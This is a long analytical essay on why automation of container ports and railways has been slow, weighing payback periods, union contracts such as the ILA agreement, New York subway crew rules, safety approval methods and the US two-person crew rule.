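GAO could not measure how well port automation works. In June 2023 its staff searched for studies published since 2018 and found too few to draw broad conclusions. They also asked for data on the effects of automation, but none was available. Its findings therefore rest mostly on interviews with 34 organizations, of which 25 were ports or terminal operators and the others included equipment suppliers and two unions. GAO also visited terminals in the United States, Belgium and the Netherlands.

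GAO's equipment count is more reliable, because the agency could check it against public information. GAO compared the ten largest American container ports with ten foreign ports chosen from the 21 busiest in its data. The table is ordered by the container's route from the ship to the gate, and counts a port if at least one of its terminals has the equipment.

| Step | Equipment | US ports, out of 10 | Foreign ports, out of 10 |
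|---|---|---|---|
| Ship to quay | Remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes | 0 | 6 |
| Quay to yard | Automated guided vehicles | 1 | 7 |
| Quay to yard | Automated straddle carriers | 1 | 0 |
| Yard | Automated gantry cranes | 4 | 9 |
| Gate | Automated gates | 10 | 10 |

Nine of the foreign ports had some automated cargo-handling equipment, compared with four of the American ones. But the foreign ports also handle more cargo, so the difference is partly because big ports automate more than smaller ones, whatever country they are in.

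Most of the people GAO interviewed said automated gates and data-sharing systems had improved performance, but they disagreed about cranes and vehicles. Two terminal operators, one American and one foreign, had expected automated equipment to be faster but found it still slower after several years. Another tried remote-controlled yard cranes but went back to conventional ones because the remote cranes were slower and its crane operators disliked them.

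A few American ports and operators (three to five, by GAO's definition) said automated equipment could take 10 to 20 years or more to pay for itself, by which time it would be near the end of its working life. If equipment lasts 25 years and saves the same amount every year, the annual return is about 9% with a 10-year payback, 4% with 15 years and 2% with 20. McKinsey puts the industry's normal return on capital at about 8%, so only the projects with the shortest payback would reach it.

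GAO describes two American projects without naming the companies. One company ran two conventional terminals in the same port and could expand onto empty land next to one of them. The plot was small and narrow, so the company had to stack containers densely to earn a return, and it chose automated gantry cranes. The new equipment needed fewer workers, but the extra cargo created hundreds of jobs. The company said it might not have automated without the empty land, because building over a working terminal would have been too difficult and costly.

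The other company spent ten years turning its existing terminals into a single automated one with guided vehicles, and had to shut down for part of that time. It told GAO that capacity had doubled and that the terminal was now the most productive in the country. But the machines broke down more often than conventional ones, and total labour costs rose, partly because the terminal handled more cargo.

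This is almost certainly Long Beach Container Terminal, since only one American port in GAO's table has guided vehicles and this terminal uses them. It cost $1.4 billion and can handle 3.5 million TEU (twenty-foot equivalent units, the standard measure of container volume) a year. Spreading the cost over 25 years at 8% gives about $131 million a year, or $37 per TEU at full capacity and $75 at half capacity. Some of the money went on new land, which a conventional terminal would also have needed. One person GAO interviewed estimated that a terminal needs at least 2.5 to 3 million TEU a year to have a chance of earning back its investment.

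### Expected and realized gains

In a 2017 survey, McKinsey asked more than 40 port executives, equipment suppliers and academics what gains they expected from automation and what gains terminals had achieved.

| | Expected | Realized |
|---|---|---|
| Operating expenses | 25 to 55% lower | 15 to 35% lower |
| Productivity | 10 to 35% higher | 7 to 15% lower |

McKinsey also estimated that an automated terminal on a new site would justify its extra cost if its operating expenses were 25% lower than a conventional terminal's, or if they were only 10% lower but productivity was 30% higher. In that trade-off, each percentage point of productivity is worth about half a point of operating expenses. If the same holds for losses, a terminal that becomes 7 to 15% less productive has to cut its operating expenses by roughly 28 to 33% to break even. Only terminals near the top of the range of savings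 achieved so far manage that, which fits McKinsey's finding that the return on capital at some automated ports was up to one percentage point below normal.

The survey is old and its figures are the respondents' judgments rather than measurements, so it is more useful for explaining what went wrong. The respondents named a shortage of skilled staff as the main obstacle, and said that even experienced engineers could take five years to train. They ranked poor data second, departments that did not work closely together third, and exceptions fourth. More than 60% of the operators agreed that a terminal with many exceptions had probably automated its old manual processes without simplifying them first.

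Operators were more positive about automation in 2021, when Knatz and colleagues surveyed all 62 automated terminals then running and received replies from 32. Managers scored 14 possible reasons for automating from 0 to 7, then scored the benefits they had seen. Safety ranked first on both lists, averaging 6.28 on each. The score for lower labour costs hardly changed, from 5.38 as a reason to 5.44 as a benefit. The score for lower cost per container fell from 5.94 to 5.63, and 38% of the managers had overestimated this benefit. Land was a pleasant surprise, as limited space scored only 3.63 as a reason but better use of land scored 4.59 as a benefit.

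These scores can't show whether a terminal's costs fell by 5% or by 40%. The managers were also judging projects their own companies had chosen, and had to remember what they had expected years before. Even these managers were disappointed by the cost per container, and McKinsey's respondents also found a shortfall there.

In the full report on the survey, *Container Terminal Automation* (Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis, 2022), 61% of the 31 terminals that answered put the time needed to see a return at more than six years, and 29% at five to six years. These findings don't conflict with the 10 to 20 years that GAO heard, because "more than six" was the longest answer available. Testing the equipment before full operations took from two months to just over three years.

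Chinese operators were much happier than American ones. The table compares the average scores for benefits at six terminals in each country.

| Benefit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Lower labour cost | 4.16 | 6.33 |
| Lower cost per container | 5.66 | 6.33 |
| More consistent performance | 4.50 | 6.33 |
| Faster truck visits | 5.50 | 4.66 |
| Testing or showing off new technology | 1.66 | 6.50 |

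The labour score is surprising because Chinese dockworkers earn less, so replacing them should save less. Knatz and colleagues attributed the difference to the strength of American unions, and knew of no case in China where dockworkers had won job protections in return for automation. Chinese terminals can therefore keep all they save on labour, while American terminals may go on paying some workers they no longer need.

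Chinese terminals also had reasons to automate that don't depend on payback. As a reason to automate, testing new technology averaged 6.00 in China and 1.16 in the United States, while government financial incentives averaged 3.50 and 0.33. State-owned groups run the Chinese ports, and ZPMC, one of the world's leading makers of port cranes, is based in Shanghai. A terminal built partly to show off local equipment can meet its goals without earning a normal return.

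The survey covers only the early Chinese terminals, and newer ones could well be cheaper and faster. Continued building suggests that port groups are satisfied, but it is weaker evidence of profit than if private companies were spending their own money.

### Two studies of Los Angeles and Long Beach

In 2022, two of the 13 container terminals at the neighbouring ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach had established automated operations: TraPac, which had spent $700 million on automating part of its site, and Long Beach Container Terminal. That spring and summer, with negotiations over a new contract approaching, employers and dockworkers each paid for a study of these two terminals.

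The Pacific Maritime Association, which represents the employers, commissioned *Terminal Automation in Southern California* (Nacht and Henry, 2022), according to the association's *Summary* of the work. The study used data from the association and the two ports. The automated terminals handled 44% more containers per acre than the conventional ones, and at times moved twice as many per paid dockworker hour. Paid hours at the two automated terminals rose 31.5% between 2015, the last year before automated operations, and 2021, compared with 13.9% at the other terminals. Nacht and Henry concluded that automation had created work.

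*Someone Else's Ocean* (Flaming and Burns, 2022) estimated that automation had eliminated 572 full-time jobs a year at the same two terminals in 2020 and 2021. It too relied on the employers' association for data, including more than 25 million records of dockworkers' shifts since 2010. The Economic Roundtable, a non-profit research group in Los Angeles, produced the study with funding from the dockworkers' union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU). Flaming told Transport Topics that the union had no say in the content (*Port Automation Hurts Economy, Says Study Funded by Longshore Union*).

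The two studies' findings on jobs can both be right because they answer different questions. Nacht and Henry compared hours worked in 2021 with hours worked in 2015. The other study's loss of 572 jobs, at terminals where hours were rising, makes sense only in comparison with the work the same cargo would have needed without automation. Nacht and Henry's figures also imply such a loss. They report that the number of containers at the two terminals more than doubled while paid hours rose 31.5%, so each container took at least a third less paid work than before.

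It is still disputed how much of that cargo would have come to the two terminals anyway. Dockworkers gained hours if automation attracted it, but lost some if it would have come regardless, and neither study settles this. The terminals' expansion also weakens the employers' comparison. Long Beach Container Terminal combined two older terminals and added reclaimed land, and TraPac automated land that had not handled containers before, so some of the extra hours probably came from the extra space. The pandemic import boom also lifted hours everywhere. It may also explain why, as Michigan Public (2022) reported, no union dockworker lost a job in those two years, though the union's contract guarantees a basic income to members without work.

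The studies also conflict on productivity. Flaming and Burns wrote that automated ports are 7 to 15% less productive, but they took the figure from other publications. The figure matches McKinsey's 2017 survey, so it probably wasn't measured at these terminals. Nacht and Henry measured a doubling locally, but in containers per paid hour, which would rise even if the cranes were slow. Knatz and colleagues add that those hours include jobs that have little to do with moving containers, such as maintaining truck trailers, and they see the figure as a comparison of operating costs rather than of how fast terminals work. The Pacific Maritime Association later claimed a smaller advantage for modern terminals, about 50% per work hour, in its 2025 annual report.

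The automated terminal does better on one independent measure. In the Port of Long Beach's weekly figures for 2021, trucks always spent less time at Long Beach Container Terminal than the average for the port's conventional terminals. This is partly because trucks pick up their trailers outside the terminal, which does not depend on automated cranes.

The union's estimate of lost work, as given in Transport Topics, is 535,848 hours and $41.8 million in wages a year. At that rate, labour savings would take 50 years to repay the $2.1 billion spent on the two terminals. The hours look too low for 572 full-time jobs, at only 937 per job. With 2,000 hours per job and the average wage of $62.44 that Flaming and Burns report, the terminals would save about $71 million a year and recover the investment in about 29 years. Both calculations leave out employee benefits such as health insurance, and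 a conventional expansion would also have cost a great deal. Even so, wage savings alone seem unlikely to justify these projects, so the owners must have been counting on the room for more cargo.

A fourth terminal in the two ports was still reportedly planning to automate, according to a 2023 UCLA Labor Center study that was commissioned by the state and had union and employer representatives on its advisory panel.

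### Where automation pays

Of the conditions under which port automation pays, high volume has the best support. In 2007 the port company APM Terminals opened the first semi-automated terminal in the United States, in Virginia, at a cost of $540 million. A recession and competition from nearby public terminals left it well below capacity, and in 2010 the company leased it to the state's port authority. In Rotterdam, the same company's automated terminal needed half the labour of its conventional one, according to Fortune (2018), but was less productive. APM Terminals blamed the automated terminal's small size and decided to roughly double its area.

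The threshold of 2.5 to 3 million TEU is only a rough guide, though. Most automated terminals handle between 2 and 3 million, which puts many of them below the threshold, and much smaller terminals in Belfast and Dublin have automated their stacking. Automating only the yard costs less than automating a whole terminal, so it should need less cargo to pay for itself.

Scarce land strengthens the case for automation because a terminal that can't stack containers densely may have to turn cargo away. In 2022 Nacht and Henry cited a port planner's forecast that the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach would be full by 2028, with almost no room to expand. A terminal in that position should compare the cost of automation with the income from the extra containers it can accept, as well as with its wage bill. A port with cheap land next to it can spread out instead, so it gains much less from automation.

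Transshipment, the transfer of containers from one ship to another, probably makes an automated terminal easier to run without determining whether a company builds one. It avoids late trucks and the final lowering of containers onto a truck. People GAO interviewed said it suits automation because no trucks or trains are involved, and officials in Singapore called it a key reason for automating there. But Knatz and colleagues found no strong link between transshipment and automation across 63 terminals, and Los Angeles and Long Beach automated even though they send most of their cargo inland.

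Building an automated terminal on a new site avoids the worst costs of converting an existing one. A company that converts a working terminal loses some of its capacity, and the income from it, while it runs two systems side by side. A company building on empty land can also lay out the yard to suit the machines. Most Chinese container terminals are on sites developed since 2000, which helps explain why automation has been easier in China.

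Few ports have all of these advantages, because a port that is short of land seldom has an empty site. The most promising projects are on reclaimed or newly acquired land beside a busy terminal, like the expansion GAO describes. Elsewhere, owners must choose between a costly rebuild and leaving the terminal as it is. American owners also face union contracts, including the East and Gulf Coast agreement renewed in 2025, that restrict what they may automate or how much labour they can save by automating.

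## Bargaining power, job protection and weak competition

Workers who can stop a whole port or railway can win high wages, which give the owner a reason to automate. But they can use the same power to delay the machines that would replace them, or to claim part of the savings.

### Why a small group can be strong

In May 2026, a strike by five unions shut down the Long Island Rail Road, the busiest commuter railway in North America, for three days. The settlement covered about 3,500 employees, according to *Long Island Rail Road Service Resumes Following Three-Day Strike* (2026). Roughly 250,000 people use the railway every weekday, according to NTD's *Negotiators Reach Deal to End Strike on North America's Busiest Commuter Rail*.

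Suppose losing the trains costs each of those riders $50 a day in time and taxi fares. The strike then does $12.5 million of harm per weekday. A 5% raise for 3,500 workers who each cost $100,000 a year comes to $17.5 million a year, so two weekdays of the strike cost the public more than the raise costs in a year. This strike was about wages, but the same arithmetic applies when a union objects to a new machine.

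The economist Alfred Marshall explained in 1890 why some groups of workers are in this position, using plasterers as his example. A builder cannot finish a house without them, and their pay is such a small part of the house's price that a raise loses the builder few sales. Crane operators and train crews fit this description well. A ship's cargo, for example, is worth far more than the wages of the people who unload it.

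Such workers can also insist that the owner go on paying some of them after the machines arrive. If g is the share of the old wage bill that the owner has to keep paying, the annual saving from the earlier investment test becomes:

S = (1 − g) × W × D − R + G

In the metro example, automation saved $300,000 a year per train, a present value of $3.4 million. If the union wins a guarantee covering half of the drivers' pay, the saving falls to $75,000 a year, with a present value of about $840,000. If the guarantee covers two-thirds, the saving is zero. It would still be zero if everyone's wages doubled, because the remaining staff would also cost twice as much. Well-paid work can therefore stay unautomated for as long as the guarantee lasts.

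### The dockworkers' contract to 2030

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts. In October 2024 its members stopped container traffic at 14 ports from Massachusetts to Texas for three days, according to FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval*. They went back to work after being promised a 62% raise over six years, but the question of automation was still unsettled.

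The two sides settled that question in January 2025, shortly before a second strike deadline and after Donald Trump, then president-elect, had publicly backed the union. The Maritime Executive reported that the ILA had said it would accept no automation or semi-automation, so the union compromised. The ILA and the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), signed the contract on March 11, 2025, and filed it a week later, according to the Federal Maritime Commission's *USMX-ILA Master Contract Memorandum of Settlement*.

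Under USMX's *Master Contract*, the top hourly rate rises from $39 to $63 by October 2029. The parties also agreed that until September 30, 2030 there would be "no fully-automated terminals developed and no fully-automated container handling equipment used". They defined "fully-automated" narrowly, as "devoid of human interaction". A yard crane that needs a person at a desk to guide the last few inches would not count, so the contract needs other clauses to cover semi-automated equipment.

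| Equipment | Rule until September 30, 2030 |
|---|---|
| Fully automated terminals and handling equipment | Not allowed |
| Remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes | Not allowed |
| New yard gantry cranes | Allowed, including by remote control, with at least one operator per crane while ships and trucks are both being served |
| Other new technology | Allowed after agreement on staffing, or after arbitration |
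| Minor technology that changes no jobs or hours | Allowed without the full procedure if the union and employer co-chairs of a joint committee agree |

The rule for yard cranes removes most of the saving on operators. Four people can control 48 yard cranes at Long Beach Container Terminal, but the same cranes would need 48 operators on the East Coast whenever ships and trucks arrived together. At the current top rate of $54 an hour, the extra 44 people would cost about $19,000 in basic pay for each eight-hour shift. An East Coast terminal can still buy the cranes to stack containers more densely, which the contract expressly allows.

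The union has less control over other technology. An employer has to notify the union and then negotiate locally for up to 120 days. If the talks fail, the joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute. If it can't, the dispute goes to an arbitrator within another 30 days. The employer may not buy the equipment until this procedure is over, and has to repeat the procedure at every terminal. The union can delay a new system for six months or more, but an arbitrator can overrule the union. FreightWaves reports that the contract also bars artificial intelligence from clerical work.

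An independent auditor can check whether an employer has kept its commitments, and an employer found in violation pays $10,000 a day. That is about $3.65 million a year, or the basic pay of 34 dockworkers at the current top rate. If the employer refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour.

The crane guarantee is narrower than early reports suggested. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, written for union activists before the full text was public, described one extra job per semi-automated crane, including cranes already in place. The final text keeps current staffing on existing cranes and applies the minimum only to new ones. The difference matters at the coast's three semi-automated terminals, one in New Jersey and two in Virginia.

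The ILA has also long taken a share of the savings from new technology. In 1960 an arbitration board ordered shipping companies to pay a royalty on containers that other workers had packed or emptied away from the pier. The money went into a fund, at rates from 35 cents a ton on conventional ships to $1 a ton on ships with more space for containers. Companies still pay two such royalties of $1 a ton each, which finance extra pay for dockworkers. Labor Notes reports that employers used to keep half of the money above a certain tonnage, but under the new deal they pay it in full.

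West Coast dockworkers belong to a different union, the ILWU, which accepted new machinery in 1960 in return for a fund that supported early retirement and guaranteed earnings. Since 2008 its contract has expressly allowed employers to automate terminals. According to Labor Notes, the West Coast is the only part of the United States with fully autonomous cranes.

Yet only a few of the 13 container terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have used this permission. If union opposition were the main obstacle in American ports, many more should have automated by now. The long payback periods and slow cranes better explain the slow uptake, although the ILWU's income guarantee also reduces what an owner can save.

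### Why New York's automatic trains carry two people

In New York, trains on the L and 7 lines drive themselves but still carry both an operator and a conductor. The conductor works the doors, while the operator has few duties beyond pressing a button every 20 seconds to show that they are alert, according to Nessen's *MTA should eliminate some jobs to prepare for budget woes, watchdog writes* (2026). London's Victoria line has the same grade of automation, GoA2, but its trains carry only one crew member.

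The Citizens Budget Commission, a fiscal watchdog, estimates that removing the operators on these two lines would save the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), the state agency that runs the subway, $36.5 million a year. It estimates that one-person crews on every line would save about $500 million, up from its 2021 estimate of $442 million. The commission wants the MTA to cut costs, but even half of $500 million would be a large saving.

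New York State forbids its public employees to strike, so the subway workers' union, Transport Workers Union (TWU) Local 100, relies more on politics than the Long Island unions do. In June 2025 the state legislature passed a bill the union had championed, with only two votes against. It would have required a conductor as well as an operator on every subway train of more than two cars, and ended the one-person trains that already run on the shuttles and at some times on four other lines. Ending them would have cost up to $10 million a year, according to a letter from four civic groups, Reinvent Albany's *Please veto A4873/S4091, prohibiting MTA use of one-person train operation* (2025).

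Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill in December 2025. The sponsors introduced a new version in 2026 that covered every train, and Reinvent Albany's *Memo of Opposition* (2026) urged legislators to reject it. In November Nessen still described one-person trains as a future possibility.

Opponents of the bill relied on a study by New York University's Marron Institute. It covered more than 400 lines in over a dozen countries and found two-person crews on only 6% of them, according to the institute's *Research on Subway Operators Influences New York Governor*. The rest had one operator or none. The sample includes systems larger and busier than New York's, so it is hard to argue that size alone makes a second person necessary. But the study did not measure how safe small crews are.

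Even after the veto, the union's contract still limits where the MTA can run one-person trains. In talks for the previous contract, the MTA asked to run trains without conductors and the union refused, according to TWU Local 100's *Leadership Discusses Record-High $870 Million Contract With Members Across the Transit System*. Negotiations for the next one began on April 9, 2026, according to LaborPress' *TWU 100 Delivers Demands to Bosses in Kickoff to Contract Bargaining* (2026), 36 days before the old contract expired. State law keeps an expired public-sector contract in force until the parties replace it, so delay preserves the existing crews.

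Those talks had not produced a contract by late November. The union's president, John Chiarello, reached a tentative deal with raises of 4% and 4.5% over two years, but the union's executive committee rejected it on November 20, mainly because it toughened penalties for absenteeism. The larger executive board, which decides whether members get to vote, was still reviewing the deal on November 25, according to The Chief's *Local 100 contract agreement with MTA rejected by union's executive committee* (2026). None of the reported terms would change the size of train crews.

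On November 4 the national union's president, John Samuelsen, wrote to Chiarello that "the very clear leverage that you had has evaporated", according to The Chief's *TWU leader threatens to block transit worker contract over concessions* (2026). New York had elected its governor the day before, so Samuelsen probably meant political leverage. The national president can also block a deal, because the union's constitution requires his written approval.

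In principle, the MTA could buy the union's consent. Savings of $500 million a year come to $12,500 for each of Local 100's 40,000 members, so the two sides could split the money and both gain. This has not happened, probably in part because the train crews would bear the losses while other members collected the payments.

### Section 13(c)

Section 13(c) of the Urban Mass Transportation Act of 1964 also makes job protection for workers a condition of federal transit grants. Before a city gets a grant, the Department of Labor has to certify that the job protections are fair to employees. They must protect individual workers "against a worsening of their positions".

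The law protects current employees rather than their positions. In a 1976 report on automatic trains, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment explained that an agency could eliminate a position once the person in it had retired or left. If 4% of the original staff leave each year, it takes 25 years to reach the full saving. In the metro example, that delay would reduce the present value of removing the driver from $3.4 million per train to about $1.4 million. An agency that can move drivers to other lines gets the savings sooner.

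Section 13(c) has not stopped cities from cutting crews. According to the civic groups, Philadelphia switched to one-person trains in 1984, Chicago in 1998 and Boston in 2012, all while the clause was in force. Honolulu opened a partly federally funded, unattended metro in 2023. It had no train drivers to protect, so the clause was much less of an obstacle there than it would be in New York.

### Safety, and who gets the money

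The unions argue that the extra staff protect the public. The New York bill called for trained staff besides the driver on every train "to ensure improved safety for passengers during emergencies", as quoted in the Manhattan Institute's *The $442 Million Question*. In an evacuation, one person would struggle to help hundreds of people spread across ten cars.

The Effective Transit Alliance's *An Open Letter Opposing the Renewed Legislative Push on Subway Staffing* (2026) answers that the MTA has run one-person trains safely since 1996. This is limited evidence because those trains run on shuttles and at off-peak hours, when an evacuation would be easiest. Accident and evacuation records from similar busy lines, some with one staff member per train and some with two, would be more useful to either side.

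The union's argument about emergencies, even if correct, supports keeping staff where they can help passengers. On the L and 7, where a computer drives the trains, the person in the cab could work among the passengers instead, as attendants do on London's Docklands Light Railway. This arrangement, GoA3, would put one person on each train, and a second would need a separate justification.

Workers also dispute who benefits from automation. In a video about the Danish company Maersk's automated terminal in Los Angeles, American dockworkers complained of "jobs lost in America and profits sent back to Copenhagen", according to S&P Global. They put the loss at about 600 jobs in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Maersk replied that the number of local dockworkers paid for at least an hour of work had grown. That does not answer the complaint, because this measure counts someone who worked one hour the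 same as someone who worked 2,000.

Employers say automation can leave workers better off by bringing in more cargo. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) describes a terminal that could handle only 775,000 containers with traditional equipment and nearly doubled its volume with modern cranes. Dockworkers can't be sure that new cargo will bring more hours than the cranes save, so they can reasonably ask for guarantees. Samuelsen made a similar point about New York when he said the watchdog wanted to balance the MTA's budget "off the backs of working people".

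But somebody also has to pay for keeping the jobs. In its presentation on the 2026 commuter rail dispute, the MTA listed higher fares, higher taxes, service cuts and fewer staff as possible ways to pay for an agreement that left work rules unchanged. Many of the people who would pay earn less than a train driver or a senior dockworker.

### Owners without rivals

A company whose competitors ran trains with half the crew would have to do the same or lose customers. The New York subway has no such competitor. No rival can build a second set of tunnels under Manhattan and sell cheaper tickets, and many riders have no other practical way to get to work.

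A private monopolist would still want to cut crews, because it could keep the savings. A public owner passes them on to riders and taxpayers, who may hardly notice. New Yorkers make roughly 1.2 billion subway trips a year, so annual savings of $500 million would come to about 40 cents a trip. A conductor who might lose a job has much more reason to call a legislator than a rider does.

Mining companies face stronger pressure because they sell ore at a world price. Cheaper haulage adds directly to profit, and a mine with high costs may have to close. Ports compete too, but the ILA contract covers employers from Maine to Texas, so a terminal in Savannah that keeps its crane operators need not worry that one in Charleston will remove its own and charge less. West Coast and Canadian ports could still take some of its cargo.

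However, nearly all metros are local monopolies, so weak competition cannot explain why some automate and others do not. Unions cannot explain all of the difference either, because Chinese cities opened thousands of kilometres of driver-operated line in the 2010s even though their metro workers have no independent union.

### Unions that lived with automation

The port of Rotterdam automated even though its dockworkers are unionized. In January 2016 they stopped work for 24 hours over the jobs they expected to lose to two new terminals. The agreement that followed ruled out compulsory redundancies until mid-2020, but the port kept the machines. American dockworkers, by contrast, won limits on the equipment itself.

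Competition probably explains part of the difference. Ships can call at Antwerp or Hamburg instead of Rotterdam, and those ports serve much of the same inland market. The two new terminals also stood on reclaimed land, where there were no existing jobs. Fortune (2025) reports that American employers point to Rotterdam as an example of what their ports are missing, but automation at Rotterdam also came with an agreement that protected jobs.

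The Paris metro is a harder case for the theory that unions and weak competition prevent automation, because it has strong unions and no direct rival. It still began running trains with one-person crews in 1968, according to the civic groups' letter, and has since converted two old lines to unattended operation. RATP could move drivers from a converted line to other lines and let retirements reduce the total, but it would have had nowhere to move them if it had automated every line at once.

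The French business magazine Capital reportedly wrote that RATP's managers kept an unwritten agreement for thirty years to automate no more than one line at a time. The unions may have asked for this limit. English-language accounts repeat the story second-hand, and an unwritten agreement leaves no text to check.

RATP has converted its old lines one after another, which is consistent with unions having slowed the process. But RATP had other good reasons to go slowly, such as reusing trains from other lines, so we cannot tell from the sequence alone how much the unions delayed the work.

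Automation also weakens strikes, the unions' main source of bargaining power. When strikes over pensions shut most of the Paris metro in December 2019, the driverless Lines 1 and 14 kept running. An owner who expects strikes can count this as a benefit of automation, and a union has a reason to resist automation even if nobody loses a job.

The same calculation may have helped end the elevator operator's job. Push-button elevators were on sale by about 1900, but large office buildings kept their operators for another half-century, partly because passengers distrusted unattended elevators. In September 1945 about 15,000 elevator operators and other building workers in New York went on strike, which kept many office workers from their desks. The elevator historian Lee Gray told NPR in 2015 that the strike was a turning point, after which building owners became more interested in automatic elevators.

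That account is plausible, but manufacturers were also improving the controls that let a group of elevators share calls without a dispatcher, and the office towers built in the 1950s gave them a market with no old equipment to replace. The strike probably sped up a change that was already coming.

Opponents of New York's crew bill compared it to requiring an operator in every elevator, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Hochul Will Veto Controversial Bill Mandating Two Operators on Most Subway Trains*. The comparison is a fair criticism of laws that fix staffing forever, but building owners had an easier choice than metros do. They could replace their elevators within months, and they competed for tenants with nearby buildings. Converting an old metro line takes about a decade, so a strike gives its owner a reason to automate but no quick way to do it.

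## Liability and safety approval when nobody is at the controls

An owner with the money, the equipment and the union's consent still needs a regulator's permission to run a vehicle with nobody at the controls, and must pay compensation if it hurts someone. People often say drivers remain because of "liability", but they may mean any of three obstacles. Safety approval is the regulator's decision, before a service starts, that the evidence shows it can run safely without staff at the controls. Liability is the duty to compensate people after an accident. Public tolerance is how willing passengers, voters and jurors are to forgive a machine for a mistake they would forgive in a person.

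A railway can overcome one of these obstacles and still face the others. A passenger injured by an approved train can usually still claim compensation. Regulators have let metros run at GoA4 for decades, yet many of the Europeans in the survey described earlier were unwilling to accept trains without staff.

### How a railway proves that it is safe

Railways mostly use two methods to judge whether a new system is safe enough. One is to show that it is at least as safe as an existing system. French engineers call this GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". "Globally" means that a railway may accept more risk in one respect, such as having nobody aboard to lead an evacuation, if it removes at least as much elsewhere, for example by stopping people from falling off platforms.

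British law instead requires an operator to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means taking any precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. The test goes back to a 1949 court case about a miner killed underground.

Suppose platform doors at one station cost £6 million over 30 years and prevent one death every 15 years. If analysts value preventing a death at £2 million, the doors bring £4 million of benefit. The doors would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but they would probably be required under the British test, because costing one and a half times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. If the doors prevented one death every 150 years, they would cost 15 times their benefit, and the operator could probably leave them out.

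A driverless line exactly as safe as the staffed line it replaces would pass the comparison, but it could still fail the British test if an affordable precaution had not been taken.

Neither method can rely on counting accidents alone, because serious ones are too rare. In 2022 American trains had 1.34 accidents caused by human error per million train miles, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024). By a common statistical rule, after N miles without an accident, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ N. A railway would therefore need about 2.2 million miles without an accident to show that its rate was below 1.34 per million, which would take 22 years at 100,000 train miles a year. Engineers instead list everything that could go wrong, estimate how likely and how harmful each event is, and show how the design prevents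 or limits it.

### An old approval in London

A regulator's approval of a system can outlast the rules it was based on. According to Hawkins's summary of TfL's leaked business case, the Docklands Light Railway can run driverless trains into platforms without doors, such as the one at Bank station, because it kept its "grandfather rights" as it grew from a demonstration project. These rights let it keep running as it did under the older rules. TfL considered platform doors essential for driverless trains on the Underground.

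The difference is only partly legal. Docklands platforms are straight and level with the trains, and the railway is less busy. Its ten busiest pairs of stations had about 18,000 boarders, compared with about 66,000 on the Underground. But the risk has risen as the railway has grown. At peak times on crowded sections, the attendant now works from the control panel at the front of the train, without the closed cab that protects an Underground driver from distraction.

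A new railway with the same trains, platforms and passengers would have to pay for platform doors, so the old approval makes the existing line cheaper to run. Older approvals also protect staffed lines, because an operator that wants to remove drivers has to prove that its trains will be safe without them. The operator of an old staffed line with open platforms doesn't have to prove that it is as safe as an automatic line with doors. British operators still have to reduce risk on old lines, but the law may not require doors on a narrow, curved platform because of their cost.

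### The American rule on crew size

A US federal rule compares one-person train crews with two-person crews. It began with an accident at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013, when tank cars of crude oil from a train with a one-person crew derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration proposed a two-person minimum in 2016, withdrew the proposal in 2019 and issued the present rule in April 2024, effective that June.

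Every covered train must have at least two crew members unless the railroad qualifies for an exception, as set out in the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The conditions for an exception depend on the railroad's size, the cargo and the age of the operation.

| One-person operation | What the railroad must do |
|---|---|
| Smaller railroad, running this way for at least two years before June 10, 2024, any cargo | Notify the agency, adopt safety procedures and fit an alerter, which stops the train if the engineer does not respond |
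| Smaller railroad, new operation without the most hazardous materials | The same |
| Smaller railroad starting to carry those materials with one person | Apply for approval |
| One of the largest railroads, any cargo | Apply for approval |

An application must include a risk assessment and show that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two. The public has 60 days to comment, and the agency normally decides within 120 days.

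Like the Docklands approval, the rule favours existing operations. A short line that began hauling crude oil with one person in 2021 can continue after giving notice, but one that began in 2023 has to apply. The agency considered two years a reasonable length for a safety record, but two years without an accident is very weak evidence that a small railroad is safe. At the 2022 national rate, a railroad that runs 100,000 train miles a year has a 76% chance of going two years without a human-error accident. A railroad with twice that accident rate has a 59% chance.

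The agency had little evidence that one-person crews are more dangerous. In 2016 it said it had no reliable statistics either way, and in 2024 it gave no dollar value for the rule's benefits because it lacked the data. It pointed instead to a 41% rise in the rate of human-error accidents between 2013 and 2022, to freight trains nearly three miles long, and to research on how engineers and conductors work together. It also noted that Positive Train Control does not perform eight of the conductor's safety tasks.

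The accident trend is weak evidence about how crew size affects safety. According to Vantuono's *FRA Crew Size Rule*, none of the largest American railroads ran one-person crews, because their labour agreements did not allow it. Most of the accidents in the trend must therefore have involved trains with at least two people aboard.

Accounts from railway workers are more useful. A former engineer described a conductor who ran out onto the nose of the locomotive to warn a child on the track after the horn and bell had failed. Others described conductors opening crossings that a stopped train had blocked, in one case for an ambulance. These accounts are good evidence that a second person on the train can help in an emergency, but they don't show how often this happens or whether a crew member in a nearby truck could do the same.

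The two best-known accidents are also ambiguous about whether larger crews make trains safer. Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew contributed to the Lac-Mégantic disaster. Later in 2013, an oil train hit a derailed grain train at Casselton, North Dakota. A multi-person crew did not prevent the collision but helped to contain the fire.

Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the rule, and the Eleventh Circuit rejected the challenge by two votes to one on August 11, 2026. The majority held that an agency whose highest priority is safety may act before it has statistical proof, since waiting for proof would mean waiting for accidents. Judge Branch dissented, objecting that the agency had reached the opposite conclusion in 2019 from much the same evidence and had now left the railroads' labour costs out of its analysis. The 2016 analysis had included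 them, with an estimated total cost for that proposal of up to $27.7 million over ten years. That would pay for about 28 jobs at $100,000 a year over that period, so the rule mostly prevents future job cuts.

The evidence hardly changed between 2019 and 2024, but the burden of proof moved from the agency to large railroads. The agency could not justify a rule when it had to show that one-person crews were dangerous. A large railroad now has to show that they are safe, with the same shortage of data. A railroad that wanted nobody in the cab would probably need a waiver or a new rule, because the approval process covers only one-person crews.

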